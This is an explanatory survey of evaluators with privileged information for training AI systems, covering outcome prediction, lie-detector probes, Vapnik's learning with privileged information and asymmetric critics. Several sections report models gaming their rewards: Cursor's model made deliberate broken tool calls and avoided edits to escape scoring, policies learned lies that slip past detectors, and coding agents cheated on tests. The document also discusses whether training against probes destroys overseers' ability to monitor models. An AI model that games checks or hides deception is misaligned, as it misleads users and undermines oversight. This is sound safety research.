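Giving every attempt the same random events can reduce the noise. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this when training agents to run simulated businesses. It restores a business to a saved day and runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events, so differences in the results reflect the agent's decisions. But when success is rare, all four may fail, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the algorithm nothing to learn from.

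### Predicting outcomes that arrive late

Another option is to train a network to predict the late outcome and use its predictions as an early score. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained their network on real conversations to predict 39 kinds of later user behaviour, including whether the user would express an insight, agree with the chatbot or come back within a few days.

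The researchers used these predictions to choose the best of four candidate replies at each turn. They tested this on simulated users, and a separate model estimated how likely each user was to return. Choosing replies by the predicted chance of return alone raised that estimate by only 0.78 percentage points, because the prediction hardly differed between candidates. Choosing by a weighted combination of 26 behaviours raised it by 1.54 points.

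Choosing replies only for user agreement did nearly as well, at 1.47 points. Signs of distress also fell, but users wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that policies of this kind made users disclose less rather than feel better.

This network takes the policy's replies as input, unlike the simulator in RLHS, so the policy can again influence the prediction. When the researchers trained a policy with GRPO on the 26-behaviour score, the estimated return rate rose by 7.41 points. The chatbot's replies also grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and users expressed fewer insights, although the score rewarded insight.

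For deployment, the researchers used the predictions to build pairs of better and worse replies and trained a policy on those instead. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the new policy raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 percentage points and after seven days by 2.60. This shows that training on predicted outcomes can improve a measured outcome. But returning is a proxy for getting better, and a chatbot that made its users dependent would also bring them back. The researchers couldn't measure depression symptoms at this scale, though they cite earlier work linking use of Ash to improvement.

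### When the policy affects what the evaluator observes

Hindsight also fails if the policy can control which outcomes are revealed. In one of the shopping examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The store had one for $950 and another for $770, but the model trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and it had the right racks, so the outcome looked fine. Partial hindsight covered only the product the customer bought, so it didn't reveal that they could have saved $180.

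Policies trained on real user behaviour have found similar gaps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on signals such as whether users keep its edits and whether they send a dissatisfied reply. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often.

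But the model also learned to avoid being scored. Cursor's system originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so the model deliberately made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed the model was making fewer edits.

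An assistant that decides when to offer help creates a related problem even if it isn't exploiting anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that the assistant sees a rejection when it makes a poor suggestion, but can't see whether the user needed help when it stays silent. Rewarding accepted suggestions therefore favours moments when users are likely to say yes, and may neglect people who would have benefited more.

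Users sometimes misjudge an outcome even after living through it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Anthropic reports that this pattern reversed when users appeared to have acted on distorted advice or value judgments, with ratings falling below average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and regretted it immediately. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them continued to rate the conversations favourably. Some had lost money or damaged relationships, and most still expressed those beliefs instead of regret. A rating collected after the outcome would have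 rewarded the policy for misleading these users.

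## Lie detectors that read the policy's internal states

A user who still believes a false answer can't report it, however long the developer waits for the outcome. But when a model has the true facts in its prompt, it tends to process a false answer differently from an honest one, and a simple classifier can detect the difference. The evaluator's privileged information here is about the policy itself. The method is similar to Christiano's proposal to show the overseer the policy's reasoning, but more modest, because it reduces the policy's internal states to one number, an estimated probability that the answer is a lie.

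### How a probe flags a lie

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the results to get z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). It learns the weights from examples already labelled as honest or deceptive.

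The developer then picks a threshold above which the probe flags an answer. The *true positive rate* is the share of lies that the probe flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe that caught about 68% of lies with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% with a rate of 1%. It caught more than 99% only when it also flagged over a tenth of honest answers.

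Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies, and the probe catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 honest answers, so more than a third of its warnings are wrong.

### An experiment with 65,000 pairs of answers

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a developer uses such a detector to label training data. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples. Each has a prompt containing several facts, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the prompt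 directly contradicts it.

The experiment assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't notice lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise lies and mark them down. The researchers used 5% of the examples, with their true labels, to train the probe, and another 5% for the final evaluation. The probe then screened the remaining 58,500 pairs and sent suspicious answers to the expensive labeller. The rewards were:

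| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

A truthful answer earned a reward of 1 even if the probe flagged it, because the expensive labeller would correct the mistake. The researchers simulated both labellers with the usual preference formula, so an undetected lie was preferred over a truthful answer about 73% of the time.

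They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences in two ways. DPO trained the policy directly on the pairs. GRPO used a reward model, trained on the same pairs, to score new answers that the policy wrote.

### When the truth pays better

If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the average reward for lying is

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p.

Telling the truth earns 1, so it earns more than lying when 2 − 3p < 1, which means p > 1/3. A harsher penalty lowers this threshold. If a caught lie lost 4 points instead of 1, lying would earn 2 − 6p, and telling the truth would earn more once p exceeded 1/6.

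The same formula shows why a developer might want a detector. In the example with 120,000 answers, labelling enough data to train a basic probe takes about 3,000 expensive checks, and reviewing the answers it flags takes another 15,000. If the developer used those 18,000 checks on randomly chosen answers instead, they would catch only 15% of lies, and a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average. With the detector, 80% of lies are caught (p = 0.8), and a lie earns −0.4 on average.

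When Cundy and Gleave trained a policy by GRPO with a detector that catches 57% of lies, 93% of the policy's answers were lies. By the reasoning above, that detector should have been more than good enough, because a lie would earn only 0.29 on average.

The calculation went wrong because 57% was the detection rate for the lies in the dataset, and the policy didn't have to tell those lies. Suppose the detector always catches one kind of lie and always misses another. A policy that tells only the second kind earns a reward of 2 every time, whatever the detector's average on the original data. Lying earns more than honesty once two-thirds of the policy's lies are of the kind the detector misses. The policy shifts toward those lies, so p falls during training. Almost all of the 93% policy's answers scored below the threshold for a warning.

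### What made policies honest

The results below come from three trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts, and from the original model.

| Training | Share of dataset lies the detector caught | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the GRPO runs with the usual KL penalty, policies were mostly honest when the detector caught around 90% of lies or more, but deception rose abruptly to above 85% when the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. That figure is less impressive given that the original model already lied in 22% of its answers, often where the prompt said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie.

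Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO scores eight of the policy's own answers to each prompt. If the reward model gives a lie a high score, training makes similar lies more common, and the next round can build on them. DPO trains only on the two answers the dataset contains for each prompt, so the policy can learn that the labels favour lies in general but has little chance to learn which of its own lies would pass. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that exploration explains the whole gap.

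The policy can learn to exploit the detector only if the reward model has learned what the detector misses. Among the 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 95% of lies leaves about 2,900 undetected, while one that catches 60% leaves 23,400. The reward model was much worse at recognising undetected lies when it had fewer examples of them. When the researchers substituted a reward model trained on the exact rewards, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce honest policies. A more capable reward model could therefore make the same detector less safe to use.

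A strong KL penalty could make up for a weaker detector. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased, but at penalty strengths below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught 91%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty worked here, unlike in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, because the reference policy was mostly honest. The default strength was 0.1, a hundred times the value DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1. A penalty that large might make it harder for a policy to learn difficult new skills.

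The researchers also tried skipping the expensive labeller and treating every warning as a proven lie. With a typical detector, this would save 48,600 checks, and the results were similar as long as the detector caught 50–90% of lies. Above 90%, deception rose again. The likely cause is false positives, which punish some honest answers and give the reward model more information about how the detector works. These runs were preliminary, but they suggest that the best threshold for labelling isn't always the one that catches the most lies.

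DolusChat has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiment can't show how much honesty reduces ordinary performance. The experiment also used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Probes became slightly more accurate on larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

### The dispute over training on detectors

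Many AI safety researchers object to this kind of training even when it seems to work. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) traces the phrase "The Most Forbidden Technique" to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who applied it to training a model against the tools used to interpret it. The objection is that a developer needs an independent way to check a finished model. Once training has rewarded the policy for a low score on the lie detector, a low score could mean either that the policy is honest or that the detector has stopped working.

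The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Activations might show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Nanda also argues that training tends to find the easiest way to raise the score, so a detector only has to be harder to beat than honesty is to learn.

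One commenter replies that the order of checks matters. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still examine its written reasoning, and one who trains on the written reasoning can still examine its activations. A developer who trains on the activations may have nothing left to examine. The commenter also worries about the burden of proof, because they expect companies to adopt any method that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many different tools, so spoiling one probe might leave others intact, and that outside researchers could easily test whether a method hides the problem.

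How much there is to lose depends on how good the detectors are, and Nanda doesn't yet trust any of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes that scored above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, where 1 means that every deceptive answer ranks above every honest one. The same kind of probe often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, so a developer who used it in training might discourage storytelling along with lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that some probes presented as deception detectors learned from examples of lying, which differs from deception because an actor can say false things without deceiving anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether the model in a test was strategically trying to mislead anyone.

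Cundy and Gleave found that accurate detectors and restrained training produced honest policies. When training produced a deceptive policy instead, the detector missed nearly all of the lies at its usual threshold, though it still scored many of them well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but raised more false alarms.

### Training with probes in 2026

In DolusChat, the probe affected only the labels. Several newer experiments put a probe's score directly into the reward, which gives the policy more opportunity to adapt to the probe.

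*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce invented facts in long answers. It trained the probes on the verdicts of a stronger model with web search, then used them to reward the policy for retracting or correcting doubtful claims. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction came from running the probes alongside the policy and inserting the policy's corrections. The trained policy alone made 10% fewer. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training could affect their scores only through the text, and they worked equally well on the trained policy. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) also used a frozen copy, and its probe for padded reasoning stayed accurate while the padding decreased.

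Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a probe to recognise cheating by a coding agent, whose prompt told it to pass the tests by any means necessary. The probe learned from every attempt to cheat, including failed ones. This avoids the problem that Wong and colleagues had with labels that covered only some of the cheating. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times the probe's score, which ran from 0 to 1. A cheat that passes and gets the maximum score therefore earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of zero earns 0. Cheating should stop paying only when λ is greater than 1, and one set of runs followed this closely:

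| Weight λ | Reward for a fully detected cheat that passes | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

"Honest" here means only that the agent didn't cheat. Under the strong penalties, 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty. The probe stayed accurate throughout training, but a detector that read only the wording of the code became less accurate. In the run that used that detector, cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions by step 240. The activation probe, which had not been used in that run, flagged 96% of the cheats. Opponents of the technique want to preserve this kind of independent check.

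Updating the probe during training is more controversial. Nanda expected it to work better than a fixed probe but to produce models that no probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by adjusting models directly to lower a probe's score. With fixed probes, the score fell but the bad behaviour continued. Training against probes updated after every step made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Contrary to Nanda's expectation, a new probe could then detect dishonesty about as well as one trained on the original model.

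The same method made another model less harmful. The model rarely refused dangerous requests, but often reinterpreted them as innocent ones. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe's score pushed the model away from harmful content without specifying what a good reply would be.

Wong and colleagues had more mixed results. On their programming puzzles, most policies still learned to cheat when a probe penalised them. In a medical task that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, a better design reduced this agreement by about 22 percentage points and lowered performance by about one point. That design used a more sensitive probe, included easier questions, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. For invented facts in biographies, the improvement was only 9 points.

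The researchers also trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs of the programming task. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, no policy learned to cheat and the probe's readings stayed stable. In seven new runs, the probe again suppressed cheating, but its readings drifted about as much as those of the ordinary probes that had failed. A policy can therefore make a detector less reliable even if it never learns to cheat.

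## Vapnik's theory of learning with privileged information

Most of the evaluators described so far use their extra information each time they score an answer. This can take a lot of work, because someone has to run the hidden tests or look up the sources for each of millions of answers. It takes less work to use the information only to train a reward model, which then scores answers without it. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, proposed a general version of this approach for classifiers in 2006. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) developed it under the name "learning using privileged information".

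An ordinary classifier learns from pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y the correct label. In Vapnik's setting it learns from triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is an extra description of the example that is available only during training, like a teacher's comments on exercises, which the student won't have in the exam. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting whether a currency will rise. The input is the exchange rate up to some moment. Historical data also contain the rates after that moment, which can serve as x*.

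The description doesn't have to be technical. In one of Vapnik's experiments, which Feyereisl and Aickelin (2013) recount in *Privileged Information for Data Clustering*, a poet described images of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on low-resolution images with these descriptions did about as well as one trained on high-resolution images.

### How SVM+ uses the description

Vapnik's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each input a score w·x + b and predicts the label +1 or −1 from its sign. The training target is y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example, where y is the correct label. An example's *slack* is the amount by which it falls short of this target. If the correct label is +1, a score of 1.4 has no slack, a score of 0.3 has a slack of 0.7, and a score of −0.5, which is a mistake, has a slack of 1.5. Training an ordinary SVM sets a separate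 slack for each example and keeps the total low.

SVM+ predicts the slack from the privileged description instead. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, write the problem as minimising

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*)

subject to two constraints for every training example i:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + b*) and w*·x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0.

The expression w*·x* + b* is the predicted slack. The first term of the objective favours a wide gap between the two classes, the second keeps the slack model simple, and the third adds a penalty of C for each unit of slack. The constraints require the classifier to do at least as well on each example as the slack model predicts, and they keep the predicted slack from falling below zero. After training, the developer discards w* and b* and keeps only the classifier.

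Suppose a pathologist's report on a biopsy image mentions abnormal cells of unclear origin. The slack model can learn that such images are hard, and the classifier then doesn't have to distort its boundary to fit them. An ordinary SVM with 1,000 images has to find 1,000 slacks. If ten numbers summarise each report, SVM+ can compute all the slacks from eleven parameters, the ten weights in w* and the constant b*.

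### From 1/√n towards 1/n

The benefit that the theory promises is faster learning. Let n be the number of training examples, and let h be the *VC dimension* of the classifier, which is the largest number of examples that it could label in every possible way. If some rule of the chosen kind fits the training data perfectly, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as h/n. If none does, the learned rule's error exceeds its error on the training data by up to about √(h/n). (Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms.)

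For n = 10,000 and h = 1, the fast rate gives 0.0001 and the slow rate gives 0.01. A learner at the slow rate would need 100 million examples to reach 0.0001. For a more flexible classifier with h = 100, the fast rate gives 0.01 and the slow rate gives 0.1, and a learner at the slow rate would need a million examples to reach 0.01.

Vapnik and Izmailov suggest that learning is slow in the imperfect case because the SVM has to estimate all the slacks as well as the boundary. To support this, they cite a proof that if an oracle told the learner how much slack the best possible rule would need on each training example, the learned rule would approach the best rule at the fast rate. The best rule's error rate is still the limit, so if it misreads 5% of biopsy images, commentary can't get the classifier below 5%.

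Real teachers don't know these slacks, so SVM+ has to estimate them from the privileged description x*. In standard situations, this estimate improves only at the slow rate, so x* speeds up learning only if it makes the slacks easy to predict.

Pechyony and Vapnik work out when this happens for Privileged ERM (empirical risk minimisation), a generalised method that allows other kinds of classifier and slack model. Their main condition is that some available slack model reproduces, from the privileged description alone, the loss of the best rule on every example that could occur. Another condition is that any slack model that understates difficulty must violate the constraints by at least a fixed amount on average, so that the learner can't gain by using one. Learning both functions together must also be easy enough to have a fast rate. Under these conditions, the classifier approaches the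 best rule at the fast rate even if ordinary learning is slow. If only the main condition fails, the bound still converges quickly, but possibly to a higher error than the best rule's.

They illustrate the result with a problem in which two very different rules have almost the same error. In one setting of the example, the better rule is wrong 24.8% of the time and its rival 25.1%, so an ordinary learner needs a lot of data to tell them apart. The teacher's descriptions are designed so that any slack model consistent with the rival has an error of at least 50%, which lets the privileged learner rule out the rival quickly. The guarantee for privileged learning has the fast rate from 12 examples onwards, and the guarantee for ordinary learning has it from about 55,000, so the advantage in learning rate is temporary even in an example built to favour privileged information.

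### The limit on how rich the description can be

In one step of their proof, Pechyony and Vapnik wrongly claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the dimensions of the classifier and the slack model. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, construct a classifier and a slack model that each have dimension h but a combined dimension of 3h. They also prove a corrected upper limit of about 13.8 × (h + h* + 1), where h* is the slack model's dimension.

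Sharoni and Sabato then study a version of Privileged ERM in which the slack model marks which training examples to ignore. They find that its worst-case guarantee can be better than the one for ordinary learning only if h* is at most about 2.25h.

This rules out a guarantee for some natural uses. For example, if the classifier will receive images of 7 × 7 pixels and the privileged description is the same image at 28 × 28, then with linear rules h is 50 and h* is 785, far above the limit of about 112. If the privileged description were instead a ten-number summary of a written report, h* would be 11, well within the limit.

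The result concerns guarantees, so a rich description may still help on a particular dataset. It also assumes that the learner can directly minimise the number of mistakes, which is often computationally infeasible. Practical methods minimise a smoother substitute, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information could help these methods by identifying outliers that would distort the substitute.

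### Generalised distillation

SVM+ applies only to one family of classifiers. Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed *generalised distillation*, which works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label y from the privileged description x*.
2. Divide the teacher's scores by a temperature T and convert them into probabilities, called soft labels. If the teacher scores "cancer" at 4 and "healthy" at 0, the probability of cancer is 98% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 4.
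3. Train a student to predict from x alone, minimising (1 − λ) × (loss on the true label) + λ × (loss on the soft label), averaged over the examples.

With λ = 0 training is ordinary, and with λ = 1 the student only imitates the teacher. With λ = 0.5 and T = 4, the student in the cancer example trains towards a probability of about 87%, halfway between the true label and the soft label.

A soft label shows how clear-cut an example is, which a plain label doesn't. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that the student should therefore learn from the teacher at a rate faster than 1/√n, but they assume this instead of proving it. They tested the method on four artificial problems, each with 50 input features and 200 training examples. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 new examples.

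| Privileged description | Teacher, which keeps the description | Ordinary training | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| A noise-free copy of the input | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

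Distillation recovered nearly all of the teacher's advantage in the top two problems and almost none in the others. A teacher with noise-free inputs is much more accurate, but the student still gets noisy inputs at test time, and information about the noise in one example doesn't help with the next. Similarly, identifying the three features that mattered for one example doesn't help when a different three matter for another. The teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a student will benefit.

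### Does privileged information cause the gains?

Several studies found benefits on real data. For instance, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) improved image classifiers with tags, lists of attributes and boxes drawn around objects in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*. But a gain can come from something else that changed when the privileged information was added. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) raised this doubt in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, where some experiments used random features in place of privileged ones.

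*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough check. It repeats the noisy-label problem from the table with more data. The distilled student stayed at 95%, while ordinary training rose from 87% with 200 examples to 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. The description was worth about 1,800 extra examples, a benefit of the kind the theory predicts. However, it gave the exact distance from the true boundary, which nobody would have in practice.

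Other gains disappeared altogether. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had reported that a teacher given full-size images of digits helped a student given shrunken ones, but they stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained for longer, a student without the teacher caught up.

In an experiment on predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, the student did best when zeros replaced the teacher's predictions. The original code divided the teacher's outputs by the temperature without converting them into probabilities, so a high temperature pushed the targets towards zero. The original researchers had credited the teacher with an improvement that came from this shrinkage.

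Provodin and colleagues also examined TRAM, a neural network with two output branches, only one of which receives the privileged information. On an artificial problem, feeding that branch zeros instead of the privileged information worked just as well, so the benefit came from the network's design. They then tried both methods on four real datasets.

| Task (privileged features) | Teacher, which keeps the features | Ordinary training | Distilled student | TRAM |
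|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting purchases (clicks and items added to the cart) | 73.2 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Detecting heart disease (age, income and similar facts) | 67.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Identifying hazardous asteroids (some of the measurements) | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Identifying smokers or drinkers (some of the medical data) | 73.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 |

The top two rows use a ranking score on which random guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 100, and the others use accuracy. The privileged features were clearly informative, but neither method passed any of that benefit to the model that works without them. The datasets are large, with about 90,000 to 900,000 examples in the three whose sizes the paper gives. The results therefore show that a developer with plenty of data shouldn't count on privileged information to help, but they don't test whether it helps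 when data are scarce.

Even a real gain may not require a privileged description. An ordinary SVM can learn anything SVM+ can if the developer gives each training example the right weight. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) learned such weights for handwritten digits from a large validation set, and their weighted SVM did better than SVM+.

A developer would like to know in advance whether a description is worth collecting. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the description's *potential*, which is the gain if the model could keep using it, from the part of that gain that remains when the description is removed. They estimate the potential from training data by comparing how well the plausible models fit with and without the description. In one experiment,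 this estimate correlated at 0.91 with the actual improvement on new data. But the models with and without the description shared the same parameters, so removing it caused no extra loss. The noise-free inputs in Lopez-Paz and colleagues' table also had great potential, but almost none of the gain remained when those inputs were removed.

### What carries over to evaluators

Vapnik's theory exactly fits the case where a reward model is trained on the scores of a judge that has an answer key, then run without the key. The judge is the teacher, its scores are the soft labels, and the reward model is the student. The experiments suggest that this training will help most when there are few labelled answers and ordinary annotators make many random mistakes.

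It won't help with facts that the reward model can't infer from the answer. In the corrosion example, a reward model without the source passage couldn't recognise an invented corrosion rate on a new question, however many of the judge's scores it had learned from.

A judge that keeps the key while it scores avoids this loss. It corresponds to the teacher in the tables, whose accuracy was up to 40 points higher than the student's. Vapnik's theory is about doing without the information, so little of it applies to such a judge. A policy that learns by imitating a privileged teacher does have to act without the information, so it faces the student's problem again.

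The guarantees also stop applying once a policy trains against the evaluator. They assume that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and they limit the average error on that distribution. If a reward model wrongly accepts 0.01% of the initial policy's answers, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million scored answers, would produce about 530 wrongly accepted answers even if the policy never changed. Reinforcement learning makes those answers more common, so the policy's later answers come from a different distribution, on which the reward model may be wrong far more often.

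Bokov and colleagues also explicitly assume that the privileged description must not depend on the model being trained. The worked solution to a mathematics problem meets this condition because it stays the same whatever the policy does. The policy's activations and its users' later ratings do not meet it, because they change as training changes the policy.

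## Critics that see the full state in reinforcement learning

Vapnik's classifiers make one prediction from each input, whereas a robot makes a long series of decisions, and what it observes at each step depends on what it did before. In this setting, robotics researchers often give privileged information to the critic, a network that predicts future reward and that developers discard after training.

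The privileged information usually comes from a simulator. A robot's camera can't see behind objects, but the simulator the robot trains in has the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. This complete description is the *state*. A task is *partially observable* if the policy's observations don't reveal the whole state. The policy then has to rely on its *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible state based on this history.

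### From camera images to a robot hand

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to robotics. The policy, or "actor", received camera images, while the critic received the simulator's positions and velocities. In the simplest task, moving a dot around a plane, an image contained 30,000 numbers and the state only four. The critic could therefore learn much faster from the state than from images, which gave the policy better guidance.

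The researchers trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on a real robot arm, with five trials each of picking up, pushing and moving a block. The policy trained with the full-state critic succeeded in all 15 trials, while one whose critic had only images failed in all 15. But policies trained with the full-state critic also failed every trial if the researchers left out either the random variation in the simulator's textures, lighting and camera position, or a technique for learning from failed attempts.

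OpenAI soon used the same design in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) to train a robot hand to turn objects. The critic received the hand's 24 joint angles and 24 joint velocities, which the policy didn't have. Researchers still train robot hands this way. The critic in *Rotation-Aware Point-Cloud Embeddings for Vision-Based In-Hand Reorientation* (2026) receives 190 numbers, including force readings from the fingertips.

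The benefit can be large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained policies to keep control of a vehicle when thrusters fail. In one test, a simple policy without memory succeeded 4.8% of the time, while the same kind of policy succeeded 66.4% of the time when the critic alone had the true fault data during training.

### Why the critic also needs the history

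Subtracting a critic's prediction from the reward actually earned doesn't change the average direction of training. But many algorithms also use the critic's prediction in place of rewards that are still to come, so that they don't have to wait for the end of an attempt. They score an action by

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the immediate reward, V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount on later rewards. Errors in V(next) can then change which actions training reinforces. The correct prediction is V(h), the average future reward that the policy earns after history h.

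Baisero and Amato compared two kinds of privileged critic with this standard. The first predicts V(h, s) from both the history and the state s. By the law of total expectation, averaging over the states that are possible given the history yields

E[V(h, s) | h] = V(h).

An individual prediction may be higher or lower than V(h), but the average update is the same as with a perfect critic that has only the history.

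The second kind predicts V(s) from the state alone. V(s) averages over all the histories that could have led to that state, including histories after which the policy would behave differently. To prove that V(s) is generally biased, Baisero and Amato consider two histories that support the same belief about the state but lead to different actions. For example, a robot might turn left four times or right four times. It sees the same views and ends up facing the same direction either way, but a policy with memory could act differently afterwards and earn different rewards. V(h) then differs between the two histories, but the average of V(s) over the belief is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

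The value of a state, V(s), may not be fixed if the policy has memory, because the likely histories behind that state depend on how much time has passed. The critic's target can therefore keep shifting during training. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fixed V(s) by averaging over all time steps with suitable weights, but it was still biased. They also proved that this bias can carry over from the critic's predictions to the policy's updates.

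### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is a standard puzzle about gathering information. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Suppose that opening its door costs 50 points and opening the other earns 20. The policy can also pay 2 points to listen, which indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random is worth −15 on average. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safe is worth

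−2 + 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 7.5.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the state is the same before and after. A state-only critic therefore makes the same prediction both times. Without discounting, the two predictions cancel, so listening always scores −2, its immediate reward.

Now suppose an untrained policy listens first only 4% of the time and otherwise opens a door at random. It earns 0.04 × 7.5 + 0.96 × (−15) = −14.1 on average, and both kinds of critic learn to predict this at the start. The average scores are:

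| First action | Critic with the state only | Critic with the history and the state |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | +21.6 |
| Open a door at random | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The state-only critic scores listening lower than guessing, so training makes listening even rarer. But if the policy started out listening more than about 9% of the time, guessing would score below −2 and training would favour listening.

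Lyu and colleagues analyzed a two-agent version of the tiger problem in which each agent listens twice and then opens a door. The state-only critic assigns listening a value of −18.175, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. But once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93 on average. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) concludes that agents trained with such a critic would skip listening and guess.

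A coding agent that reads a file before editing it is in a similar position, because reading leaves the project unchanged. A critic that had the project's files but no record of what the agent had read would give the agent no credit for reading.

The problem did not arise for Pinto and colleagues' robot because its camera had a clear view of the whole workspace, so each image contained essentially the same information as the state. Baisero and Amato prove that a state-only critic is unbiased when each observation contains exactly the same information as the state and the policy uses only its latest observation.

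### How much the bias matters in practice

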